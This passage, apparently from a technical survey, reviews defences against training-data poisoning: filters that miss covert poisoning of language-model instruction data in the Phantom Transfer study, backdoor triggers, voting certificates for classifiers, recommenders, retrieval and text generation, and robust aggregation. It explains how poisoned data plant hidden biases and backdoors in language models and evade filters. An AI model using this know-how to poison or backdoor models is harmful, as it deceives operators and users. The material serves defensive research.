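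The attackers in this study knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They also had to deceive only automatic filters, and a person reading the poisoned emails might well have noticed something odd. Those assumptions are reasonable for testing a security measure, but an actual spammer would probably do worse. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have since also beaten defences that look for outliers in a network's internal representations.

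### Filters on language-model data

The fullest test of these defences on language-model data is the *Phantom Transfer* study by Draganov and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and later revised. They used the 52,000 records of Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and tried to give models a hidden liking for one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They had already removed any answer that detectably referred to the target, and the remaining records looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

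The researchers tested 11 defences and measured detection rates for two kinds of filter. One looked for words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset, and caught between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned records. The other used a language model as a judge. It caught at most 1.2% without information about the attack, and 1.4% to 5.8% when given the target and a description of how the attack worked. Both filters flagged clean records about as often, so these rates are little evidence that they could detect poisoned records.

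The same filters did well on cruder attacks. Both caught every poisoned record in a dataset where the backdoor's trigger was an odd made-up word. The fully informed judge also caught every poisoned record in two datasets that plant a broader change of behaviour, while the word filter caught all of them in one and none in the other. In a further check, a judge with a full description of the attack found all the answers that contained a hidden code and removed no ordinary ones. The failure on the main datasets therefore came from what those datasets contained, not from a fault in the filters.

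Draganov and colleagues also tried four methods that look for outliers among numerical representations of the records: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. Isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that become separated from the rest after only a few splits. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, on the records each filter left. The table shows how often the model named the target when asked for a favourite, such as a favourite religion. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

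| Target | Random removal of 10% of records, for comparison | Activation clustering | Isolation forest | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 50% | 56% | 72% |
| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 68% | 82% | 78% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 76% | 57% | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 32% | 36% | 36% |

Spectral signatures did no better than deleting records at random. Activation clustering was slightly better for all four targets, but each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

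These four results are weaker evidence than they look, because the methods search for a minority that differs from the majority, and every record in these datasets was poisoned. Tran and colleagues' proof requires less than half of the data to be poisoned. They also relied on a network trained on the poisoned data to amplify the signal, whereas Draganov and colleagues took their representations from a general-purpose sentence encoder. Draganov and colleagues did not run the four methods on the cruder attacks, so it is unclear whether these versions would have caught anything. The table shows that an operator cannot simply run these procedures on instruction data and expect protection, but it leaves open how well they would work against a small minority of such poisoned records.

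The judge's failure is more convincing because a judge can examine records without needing a clean majority. The judge also failed in a backdoor experiment where half of the 50,000 records were clean. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned records for the same four targets stopped only the Stalin attack. Paraphrasing every answer with another model usually weakened the bias but did not remove it.

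An operator with less poisoned data may be better off, because the strength of the bias depended on the poisoned share. An attacker who controls 2% of the records might achieve little even without a filter. The attack also relied on short answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. Questioning the trained models directly was more promising than filtering. A language model that reviewed their answers flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but it also flagged a clean model about 30% of the time. It did much worse when the bias appeared only with a trigger.

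A recommender can have a similar problem when its filter examines the wrong part of the data. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) attacked recommenders that use a language model to read product descriptions and photographs. On a set of clothing reviews with about 39,000 users, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the accounts, or roughly 39. The promoted product was on nobody's list of 20 recommendations before the attack and on 71.70% of the lists afterwards.

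Guan and colleagues tested a filter derived from the old fake-profile detectors. It learned from clean data the usual statistics of user histories, such as their length and the popularity of their items, and removed histories that did not fit. The product still appeared on 71.74% of lists, because the attack worked mainly through altered text and images, which the filter did not check. Two filters that cleaned up the text reduced the figure only to 71.0% and 68.2%. The researchers did not test a filter for images, or one that checks text and images together.

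Three older attacks that only add fake interactions put the product on at most 13% of lists in the same setting. A platform that switched to such a recommender but kept its profile detector might therefore be guarding against the less effective attacks.

### Can a filter tell a planted pattern from a natural one?

Better measurements might fix some of these failures, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data without making assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

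If pictures of cats often contain whiskers, a classifier learns that whiskers suggest a cat. If an attacker adds hats to pictures of cats, the classifier learns in the same way that hats suggest a cat. Older methods for handling corrupted data avoid this problem by assuming that the clean data have a known form, such as a bell curve, from which the corruption departs. Nobody has a comparable description of what photographs look like, so a filter that uses only the images and labels has no principled way to reject hats while accepting whiskers.

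Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to pictures of other things then made the classifier more likely to label them as cats. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted: when the classifier was trained on the original dataset, adding a small tennis ball to a picture could make it label the picture "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar triggers in several image classifiers and a language model, all trained on clean data.

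The examples support the claim that planted and natural features can have the same effect on a model, but they are weaker evidence that the two always look alike in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues call their images "at least somewhat" realistic and suggest that better editing would make the hats harder to spot. A person might notice hundreds of cats in pasted hats, but would be relying on knowledge about cats and hats, and the argument is that a filter needs assumptions of this kind.

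*EX-RAY* (2021) presents a method for telling planted triggers from natural ones. It compares the features in a suspected trigger with the features that normally distinguish the two classes involved. If they match, the trigger is probably natural. The method is useful, but it does not refute the argument, because it assumes that an attacker's trigger will not be made of those distinguishing features. An attacker who knew about the method could try to violate that assumption.

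A more serious limitation is that the argument covers only filters that use nothing but the content of the data. An operator may also know that all the cats with hats came from the same 20 accounts, so the sources could look abnormal even if the images were indistinguishable from natural ones. The argument therefore applies most strongly to datasets that have lost the record of who contributed what.

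Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. To measure a feature's strength, they train models on many random subsets of the data and define g(k) as the average performance on records with that feature when the subset contains k of them. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from adding one more. They reason that an effective backdoor must produce a large gain at some k, because the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned records but changes its output when there are enough of them.

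In the same eight tests on CIFAR-10, removing the records with the strongest feature restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by roughly 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. But the researchers trained 100,000 models for each test, which would be impossible with large language models.

The assumption also failed in one test, because there was so much poison that a random half of the data already contained more than the backdoor needed. Adding another poisoned record changed nothing, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Using subsets of 30% solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it by looking at records they knew to be poisoned, which an operator could not do. An attacker also does not need the strongest feature in the dataset, only one strong enough to work. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any stronger feature would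 make a better backdoor. That is fair as a definition, but an operator would still rather delete the planted pattern than a natural feature such as tennis balls.

Simple filters are still worth using. They may fail against an attacker who has studied them, but many attackers won't have. Koh and colleagues found that none of the earlier attacks they tried got past their five filters, and the filters in the *Phantom Transfer* study caught every record with the made-up trigger word. Simple filters also take little computation compared with retraining a model, and they do little harm to accuracy where the data are redundant.

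How much these filters help depends on who is attacking. Fake accounts run by a simple program may well look alike, whereas paid crowd workers have genuine rating histories. A filter's results against known attacks also don't show how many fake accounts an adaptive attacker could get through. Even if the filter caught 19 of 20 in tests, such an attacker may get all 20 through, so any defence applied after the filter should still be able to withstand 20.

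## Splitting the data among many models and taking a vote

If a filter lets all 20 fake accounts through, the operator can still limit their effect without working out which records are poisoned. The operator divides the data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. A poisoned record affects only the model trained on its group, so a few poisoned records can change only a few votes.

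### How a vote absorbs poison

Suppose the operator in the running example sorts the 1,000 contributors into 100 groups of 10 and trains an image classifier on each group's data. Given a new photograph, 72 of the classifiers vote "dog" and 28 vote "wolf". The 20 fake accounts can belong to at most 20 groups, so the attacker can switch at most 20 votes from "dog" to "wolf". "Dog" would still win, 52 to 48.

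Now suppose the operator uses 50 groups of 20 contributors, and the vote is 38 to 12. The winner's share has risen from 72% to 76%, but the result is no longer guaranteed, because switching 20 votes would make it 18 to 32. Even if the 20 accounts were assigned to groups at random, they would reach about 17 groups, and 14 are enough to change the label.

Each switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so it cuts the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result withstands b corrupted models whenever

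n₁ − n₂ > 2b

A lead of 44 votes therefore withstands 21 corrupted models, and a lead of 26 withstands 12. Even a unanimous vote fails once the attacker controls more than half of the models, so the total number of models limits how many corrupted models any guarantee can cover.

The argument also applies when the data already contain the fake accounts. If the vote is 72 to 28 for "dog", and the operator is right that there are no more than 20 fake accounts, the operator can conclude without a clean copy of the data that the honest data alone would also have produced "dog".

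This reasoning assumes that a single bad record gives the attacker complete control of a model. That is very pessimistic, but it means the guarantee holds for any kind of model and any kind of poison, including records with correct labels. The guarantee also covers backdoors, because the operator can count the votes on the photograph that contains the trigger.

The operator has to split the data by the same unit used to measure the attacker's budget. If the operator assigned records to groups individually, one account with 100 records could affect all 100 groups. A guarantee against 20 fake accounts therefore requires keeping each account's records in the same group.

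### Deep partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, made this into a working method for neural networks. It has three steps:

1. Calculate a number from the content of each record and use it to assign the record to one of k groups. For images, they added up the pixel values, divided by k and took the remainder.
2. Train a model on each group, with the records in a fixed order and the random settings fixed in advance.
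3. Count the models' votes on each new input, and break ties by a fixed rule.

The proof requires that each record's group not depend on the other records, and that training be deterministic. If the operator assigned records to groups in the order they arrived, an attacker could insert one record at the top of the list and shift every later record into a different group. If training had a random element, models could change their votes even when their data stayed the same. Levine and Feizi count each added or removed record as one change. They count altering an existing record as two, because the record may leave one group and enter another.

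They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of training records that can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to get the right label.

| Dataset | Training records | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
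| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Using more models raises the maximum possible guarantee but leaves each model with less data to learn from. A model can learn something useful about digits from 20 examples, so 3,000 models still vote well. Photographs are harder to learn, and on CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 raised the maximum fivefold but lowered the actual guarantee from nine records to five, because the weaker models disagreed more and the winning label had a smaller lead. The same theorem applies in every row, but it protects against changes equal to 0.85% of the digits and only 0.018% of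 the photographs.

These figures are somewhat conservative, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned records for each test image. A real attacker would have to choose one set for all of them.

Levine and Feizi also found a way around the weakness of small groups when the attacker can change labels but not images. In that case, every model can learn the general features of photographs from all the images, without their labels, and the operator divides only the labels among the groups. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate, and 392 wrong labels could not change the result for at least half of the test images. Sharing this training makes a large vote practical, but the attacker must be unable to tamper with it, since any tampering would affect every model.

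### Random samples instead of separate groups

Bagging is an older technique that trains each model on a random sample of the data and lets the samples overlap. One poisoned record can then end up in many samples, so counting the affected groups no longer works. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) bases its proof on the chance that a sample contains no poisoned records.

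If the attacker has altered r of n records, and each sample consists of k random draws, that chance is (1 − r/n)^k. The attacker can influence only the remaining samples. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of all possible samples whose models vote for the winner and the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the prediction is safe if

p₁ − p₂ > 2[1 − (1 − r/n)^k]

The required lead is twice the share of samples that include a fake account, for the same reason as before. In the running example, about 18.3% of samples of 10 accounts would include at least one of the 20 fake ones, so the winner needs a lead of 36.6 percentage points. A vote of 72% to 28% has a lead of 44 points and is safe. With samples of 20 accounts, the required lead rises to 66.5 points, so a vote of 76% to 24%, with a lead of 52 points, falls short.

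Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the researchers trained 1,000 models and used their votes to estimate p₁ and p₂. This makes the guarantee statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance that any certificate among all the test images was wrong. On the handwritten digits, each model learned from only 100 images, yet the vote gave the right label and a certificate against 100 poisoned records for 91.1% of test images.

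Jia and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve this bound without assuming something about how the models learn. Levine and Feizi nevertheless report larger median guarantees on both digits and CIFAR-10, because they split the data into separate groups so that each record affects only one model. Bagging has the advantages that it works with randomized training methods and that the operator can add models without making each one's sample smaller.

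### From one label to a list of films

Jia and colleagues built on the bagging proof in 2023 with PORE, the recommender defence introduced in the first section. To move the idea across, they treated a user as the input, a film as a label and a fake account as the unit of poison. PORE then works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of s users and keep their whole rows of ratings.
2. Build an ordinary recommender from those rows, and have it name N′ films for each user in the sample.
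3. Repeat this many times, and count how often each film comes up for each user.
4. Recommend the N films with the most votes.

Jia and colleagues choose a set of films to protect and calculate how many of them are guaranteed to stay among a user's N recommendations, whatever ratings the fake accounts give. This number, r, is the certified intersection size. The protected set could be the list the user would have received without an attack, in which case r is the number of recommendations guaranteed to survive. In most of their experiments, it was the films the user had rated but whose ratings the researchers had held back. Dividing r by N then gives a guaranteed minimum for precision, the share of recommended films that are in the held-back set.

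The old proof tests each protected film against its strongest rival, assuming that every corrupted vote helps that rival. But a rival that overtakes a protected film fills only one place on the list. To leave fewer than r protected films among N recommendations, the attacker has to get at least N − r + 1 rivals onto the list, and those rivals must share the corrupted votes.

Suppose the attacker controls 20 recommenders, each of which names one film, and the list has ten places. To remove every protected film from the list, the attacker must lift ten rivals onto it. Those rivals share 20 corrupted votes, so at least one gets no more than two. The old proof in effect assumed that each rival could get all 20. The new proof uses the lower limit wherever that helps.

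The gain is largest when the operator guarantees only that some of the protected films stay on the list. To guarantee that all ten stay, the operator has to prove that not even one rival can displace a film, and a single rival can still receive all 20 votes. PORE therefore does not protect against a seller who promotes a single product.

Jia and colleagues tested PORE mainly on two sets of film ratings, MovieLens-100k and the larger MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users. For each set they built 100,000 recommenders, each from a sample of 200 users for the smaller set and 500 for the larger, with N′ = 1 and N = 10. A recommender votes only on the lists of users in its sample, so about 21,000 of the 100,000 voted on each user's list in the smaller set.

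Without an attack, voting reduced precision little or not at all. With samples of 300 users on MovieLens-100k, precision was 0.331 for a single recommender trained on all the data and 0.333 for the vote. With samples of 1,000 on MovieLens-1M, voting lowered precision from 0.270 to 0.263 with one recommendation algorithm and raised it from 0.324 to 0.363 with another. Training on small parts of the data hurt the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers far more, so the method suits the recommenders in these tests better.

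The guarantee is weaker than the size of the ensemble suggests, because large samples rarely avoid every fake account. If the operator in the running example drew 200 of the 1,000 accounts, only about 1% of samples would contain none of the 20 fake ones. Smaller samples would be safer but make the recommendations less accurate. The joint proof still gave a much better guarantee than the directly adapted one, which could guarantee nothing on MovieLens-10M once there was a single fake account.

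PORE needs a clean rating matrix to calculate r because its proof covers only fake accounts added to clean ratings. A proof that also covered removing accounts might lift this requirement. Computation is another obstacle, and on MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues cut the number of recommenders from 100,000 to 1,000 because each took longer to train. Fewer recommenders still give good recommendations, but the vote shares are less certain, which weakens the guarantee.

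### Numbers, devices and actions

This defence transfers more easily to regression than to recommendation. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) divided the records among many models and used the median of their predictions. To check whether the median could rise above some limit, they counted each model's prediction as a vote for "below" or "above". This is classification with two labels, so the existing certificate for classification applies without a new proof. If 73 of 101 models value a house at no more than $300,000, an attacker can corrupt 22 of them and the median will still be no more than $300,000.

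Their best-known result is that 50% of predictions were guaranteed to stay accurate with 1% of the training data corrupted. It comes from two small datasets of about 2,600 records each, one on house prices and one on life expectancy. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 15% of the true price or within three years of the true life expectancy. The method used overlapping groups, and its guarantee covered only deleted records.

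A guarantee against deletions also helps against poisoners, who usually add records, by the same backwards argument. If a prediction stays within the limits whichever 26 records the operator deletes, it also stays there when those 26 are the attacker's. A simpler method took the median price of the most similar houses in the data, counting each house as a vote. It guaranteed fewer predictions, 30% on house prices, but withstood 4% corruption and also covered added records.

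Federated learning already spreads the training data across separate devices, so the devices are natural units to divide. *FLCert* (2022) sorts them into groups, either at random or without overlap, trains a model on each group, and has the resulting models vote on the label. The predicted label provably stays the same under any attack by a bounded number of hostile devices. The method suits federated learning because the server doesn't need to see any training records, and the guarantee holds whether a hostile device tampers with its data or sends made-up updates. The arithmetic of the running example applies directly, with 100 groups of 10 devices.

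In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied voting in offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from recordings of earlier attempts. They divided whole recordings among up to 50 groups in most tests, trained a separate program on each group, and had the programs vote on every action. Because the actions follow one another, an attacker can do damage by winning only a few votes. In the video game Breakout, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way just as the ball arrives loses the ball, however good the other moves were.

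Wu and colleagues therefore gave two guarantees, one for a single action and one for the minimum total score. They found the minimum by following every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause and taking the lowest score. The number of sequences grows quickly, so they calculated this only for short stretches, 75 steps in Breakout. They also assumed that the same action always has the same effect.

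Votes can also be pooled over several consecutive steps, which can widen a narrow lead. Pooling helped in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, where the right move is usually the same as a moment before. It lowered scores in Breakout and a driving simulator, where good play requires quick changes. With 50 programs voting separately at each step, the average Breakout score was about 60, compared with 98 for one program trained on all the recordings, although scores varied enormously between runs. In the driving simulator, the two approaches scored about the same.

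The vote protected against changes to only a small share of the data. Even the most secure decision in Freeway withstood changes to only 0.02% of the 121,892 recordings, or about 24. A vote among 50 programs can withstand changes to at most about 25 recordings, half the number of programs, however many recordings there are.

### Text classification and retrieval

Text classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can vote as image classifiers do. In *TextGuard* (2023), Pei and colleagues divided the training data among several classifiers and took a majority vote on the label. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, describe the result as a guarantee against backdoors triggered by particular words.

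A retrieval system can use voting without training extra models. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the language model answer the question once from each group. A few bad passages can then corrupt only a few answers, and the method's guarantee on the combined answer is based on this limit.

The answers are hard to combine because correct ones can be worded differently. If asked for the highest mountain, the model might answer "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" or "Everest is the highest", and a plain count would treat these as three different answers. RobustRAG has two solutions. The first picks out keywords that occur in many of the answers and has the model write a new answer from them. The second compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word when it reads each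 group of passages, and accepts a word only if its lead over the other words is large enough.

This defence depends on the attacker's share of the retrieved passages, which may be far larger than their share of the whole store. The attacker in the running example runs 2% of the sources. But if they write pages to match one particular question, those pages could take most of the ten places in the search results, leaving few votes for the honest 98% of sources.

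### Generated text

Ghitu and Wicker extended the vote to models that write free text. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice affects everything that follows. They therefore had the models vote on each token in turn, choosing from the vocabulary, and gave the winner to all the models before the next vote. The closest vote determines how strong the guarantee is for the whole passage.

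A defence often doesn't need to keep every word of an answer the same. An answer that begins "To clean" is as good as one that begins "You should clean". Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that poison cannot change the text at all, from validity, which means that poison cannot produce a particular harmful text.

An attacker may need to corrupt many more models to make a harmful word win than to merely change which word wins. Suppose 40 of 100 models vote for "You", 35 for "To", 25 for "Use" and none for a harmful word. An attacker who corrupts three models can make "To" win, 38 to 37. To make the harmful word win, the attacker must corrupt 26, because that word has to beat all three others. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates how many models the attacker must corrupt to make the harmful word win. It moves votes to that word from whichever word is ahead until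 the harmful word wins.

Their strongest result is for an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training records into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each group. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 records, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid command. The highest possible number was 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. The certificate shows that poison did not change the choice, but the choice can still be wrong.

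Fine-tuning works with so little data because all 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, which has already learned the language. As before, this shared foundation is also a weakness, because the certificate covers only the fine-tuning records. If someone had planted a backdoor in the pretrained model, all 500 copies could inherit it and vote together for the attacker's command, while the certificate would still indicate strong protection.

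Longer answers were much harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between answers into 20 groups and trained models of one to four billion parameters. With one poisoned comparison, the best method guaranteed that about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine, no method guaranteed more than 1.3 tokens on average. The basic method could rule out a chosen harmful answer over longer stretches, averaging 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned comparison and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned comparisons.

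Voting on whole phrases would be faster than voting on tokens, but it splits the vote among different wordings. Running many models is also slow. The tool-using agent took 150 seconds to respond when one graphics processor ran all 500 models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them all at once would bring the time back down but would need far more hardware. Changing only the last three layers of each model made the agent about six times faster, since the models could share the rest of the computation, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 records.

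In practice, voting protected against more poisoning than the guarantee covered. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to put poison in all 20 groups and void every certificate. One attack, meant to make the model mention the company Tesla, succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. Voting also reduced the success of the other attacks tested. One possible reason is that each model received only a twentieth of the poisoned records, and some attacks need a minimum number to work. Another is that the corrupted models favoured mentioning Tesla at different points in the answer, so there were rarely enough of them at any one point to outvote the rest.

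An operator might avoid the running costs by training one model on what several others agree on. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes learning from several teacher models to reduce subliminal learning, in which a model picks up hidden traits from another model's output that seems unrelated to them. Agreement can help only if the teachers do not share the hidden trait. A voting certificate also would not automatically carry over to the new model, since a few bad answers that got through the vote would become part of its training data and could affect everything it writes.

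### Why pretraining is a poor fit

Pretraining creates the foundation that later stages build on, so the models have no trusted foundation to share at this stage, and each would have to learn language from its own part of the web. Dividing the 260 billion tokens that trained Souly and colleagues' largest model among 100 models would leave each with 2.6 billion. At the same ratio of text to parameters, that is enough for a model with 130 million parameters, a hundredth of the size. A vote among 100 such models could correct some of their separate mistakes but could not add abilities that none of them had.

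Training need not take more compute in total, since each model would see only a hundredth of the text. The larger increase in compute comes after training, because all 100 models have to run for every token of every answer. A certificate against 250 poisoned documents would also require more than 100 models. Even if the operator grouped pages by site, comments planted on 250 different websites could each fall into a different group. The operator would then need more than 500 models and a nearly unanimous vote.

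But the certificate may be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned document is enough to take over a model. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked. If smaller models have the same threshold, an attacker facing 100 models would need about 250 documents in each of 51 groups, or 12,750 in all. Planting a simple backdoor would then take about 50 times as many documents as it would without splitting the data, even though the formal guarantee would never cover more than 49.

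Turning that estimate into a guarantee would require proof that no small set of documents can control a model's behaviour. Hammoudeh and Lowd attempted something similar for their much smaller models. To show that deleting any one record would not change a prediction, they retrained the model once for every record, without that record. Covering two deletions would have meant retraining for every possible pair, which they did not do. Even retraining once per record would take too much computation for a language model trained on millions of documents.

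## Limiting how much any contributor can change the result

Voting certificates are pessimistic because they assume that one poisoned record can take over a whole model. An operator can instead train a single model and limit how far each contributor can move it. A system has bounded influence if no contributor can change the result by more than a fixed amount, whatever data they supply. The operator doesn't have to work out who is hostile, so attackers can't evade the limit by appearing honest. But the limit also applies to honest contributors, and limiting each account does little against an attacker who can open any number of accounts.

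### Medians, trimmed means and clipping

Systems usually combine numbers from many contributors by taking the mean, which one contributor can control. If 999 devices in federated learning send values near zero for one of the model's parameters and a hostile device sends 1,000,000, the mean is about 1,000. Star ratings are safer because the scale limits each contributor's effect. One rating between 1 and 5 can move a mean of 1,000 ratings by at most 0.004.

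The median, or middle value, needs no such scale. In the running example, the 20 fake accounts can move the median only from the 50th to about the 51st percentile of the honest values, however extreme the fake values are. This protection fails once the attacker supplies half of the values. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If the operator drops 20 from each end, any remaining fake value lies between honest ones. A server can combine model updates by applying either rule to each parameter separately.

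Clipping limits the size of a whole update. During training, each record or device produces a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and strength of the change its data would make to the model. If a gradient is longer than some limit c, the operator shrinks it to length c and keeps its direction. With F hostile contributors among N, the average of the clipped gradients then differs from the honest average by at most 2cF/N, or 0.04c in the running example. This limit applies to a single round of training. Small changes in the same direction can add up over many rounds, although the honest gradients counteract them more strongly as the model gets worse.

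### Looking for gradients that push the same way

Poisoned records can have gradients of ordinary length and still do harm, because they all push in the same direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, developed a procedure that looks for this shared direction. It works with any model that learns by minimising a loss, which is a measure of its errors on the training data:

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way.
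2. Calculate each record's gradient at the trained model and subtract the average gradient.
3. Score each record as in spectral signatures, by its squared distance from the average along the direction in which these differences vary most.
4. If the scores are low overall, keep the model. Otherwise, remove some of the highest-scoring records and start again.

Sever computes its scores from gradients instead of a network's internal representations, so an operator can also use it on models without such representations and on models that predict numbers instead of labels.

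Sever deletes suspicious records, as a filter does, but the operator doesn't need to find every poisoned one, because its guarantee limits how far those that remain can pull the average gradient. Suppose that a share ε of the records is poisoned, that the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction at every setting of the model's parameters, and that there is enough honest data for their average gradient to be accurate. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, Sever finds a model at which the true average gradient has a length of at most a constant times σ√ε. This is close to a point where training on unlimited clean data could have stopped.

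The limit does not grow with the number of parameters, d. Simpler ways of removing outliers tolerate poisoning of only about 1/√d of the training data, which is 1.4% for a model with 5,000 parameters and 0.1% for one with a million. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Sever's model is nearly as good as the best one available. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that Sever reaches a point where training could have stopped, and the model at that point may still be poor. Because the guarantee concerns the average loss, it does not rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger.

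Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on linear models, using an attack that Koh and colleagues had developed to get past filters. With 1% poison, a spam classifier's error was at most 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% without poison. With 3% poison, the error reached up to 13.5%. The model had classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradient was zero and Sever could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of removal brought the error back to 7.4% or less. The researchers chose how many records to remove based on how much poison they had added, which an operator would have to guess.

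### When few people have rated an item

Fake accounts can be a small share of all accounts but supply a large share of the ratings for one item. Suppose all 980 honest users in the running example rate a film 3, and the 20 fake accounts rate it 5. The mean rises only to 3.04. If just 30 honest users have rated the film, the same fake ratings raise the mean to 3.8, though the median stays at 3. With 15 honest ratings, the fake ones are in the majority and the median becomes 5. The attacker has only 2% of the accounts in each case, so a defence that tolerates 2% hostile accounts across the platform can fail on any item that few people have rated.

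*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in federated recommenders, where each device sends gradients only for the items its user has interacted with. If the server treated missing gradients as zeros, the zeros would outnumber the real values and pull the result towards zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the gradients for each item separately, using only the devices that had sent one. This makes the median usable, but the number of malicious devices needed to corrupt an item's median then depends on how many devices sent a gradient for that item.

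Zhang and colleagues used data from the games shop Steam, with 3,753 users and 5,134 games, in which 97% of the games had fewer than 200 interactions. An attacker with 5% of the accounts has about 197, enough to outnumber the honest users of almost any of those games. The researchers found that this many hostile accounts could severely damage recommendations even when the server used the median or clipped the gradients.

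Without a defence, 3% poisoning was enough to reduce the recommender to roughly the level of guessing. For each user, the recommender had to rank one game they had played against 100 they had not. It put the played game in the top five for 57% of users when it was not attacked, and for between 1% and 7% under the researchers' attacks. Guessing would do so for about 5%.

In another test, with 10% hostile accounts and a recommender based on a graph neural network, attacks did more damage when the server used the median than when it used the mean. When most values are hostile, the median is a hostile value, but the mean still includes the honest ones.

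### A limit for each item

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proposed a limit on each voter's influence that holds however few people have rated an item. A voting system is L-Lipschitz resilient if deleting everything any one voter supplied changes each item's score by at most L. F fake accounts can therefore move any score by at most F × L.

Neither the mean nor the median has this property. If only one person rates a film, that rating is both the mean and the median. One rating can also change the median a lot when many people have rated the film. If 500 people rate it 1 and another 500 rate it 5, the next rating becomes the median.

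Allouah and colleagues therefore modified the median. They measure each voter's score θₙ as a difference from a default value, and choose the item's score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

Each voter pulls the result towards their own score with the same force, however far away that score is. The z² term pulls the result back towards the default, and its pull grows as the result moves further away. Suppose the default is three stars and L is 0.05. On the film with 15 honest ratings of 3 and 20 fake ratings of 5, the fake ratings outnumber the honest ones by five, so the score rises by 5 × 0.05 to 3.25, whereas the ordinary median was 5. If only the fake accounts have rated the film, its score rises by 20 × 0.05 to 4.

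The drawback is that the formula treats 20 genuine fans the same as 20 fake accounts. If 20 genuine fans each gave a film five stars, it would also score 4, and it would need 40 five-star ratings to reach 5. The drawback is smaller for popular items if the operator uses another of the researchers' rules, which clips each score to a range around the modified median and then takes the mean. The range widens as more people vote, so with the same default and L, any film with at least 320 ratings gets its ordinary mean.

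Voters also use scales differently, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. The full method puts everyone's scores on a common scale before combining them. Allouah and colleagues proved that if all voters have the same underlying preferences, and any two voters have enough rated items in common to compare their scales, the method recovers those preferences once each item has more than N₀ voters, where

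N₀ = (8/L) × (largest difference between two items' true scores ÷ smallest non-zero difference)²

For items whose true scores are whole stars from 1 to 5, and L = 0.1, this comes to 1,280 voters per item. Halving L doubles that number. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the method did well in simulations with only 150 voters. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack, and gave better results than no limit when some voters were malicious. But when voters had rated very few items, a simple median of rescaled scores was more accurate. The honest voters in these simulations all had the same underlying preferences, so the results don't show how much the limit would reduce accuracy on a platform where people's preferences differ.

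The limit need not be the same for everyone, and some systems let it grow with good conduct.

### Why nearest-neighbour recommenders are easier to manipulate

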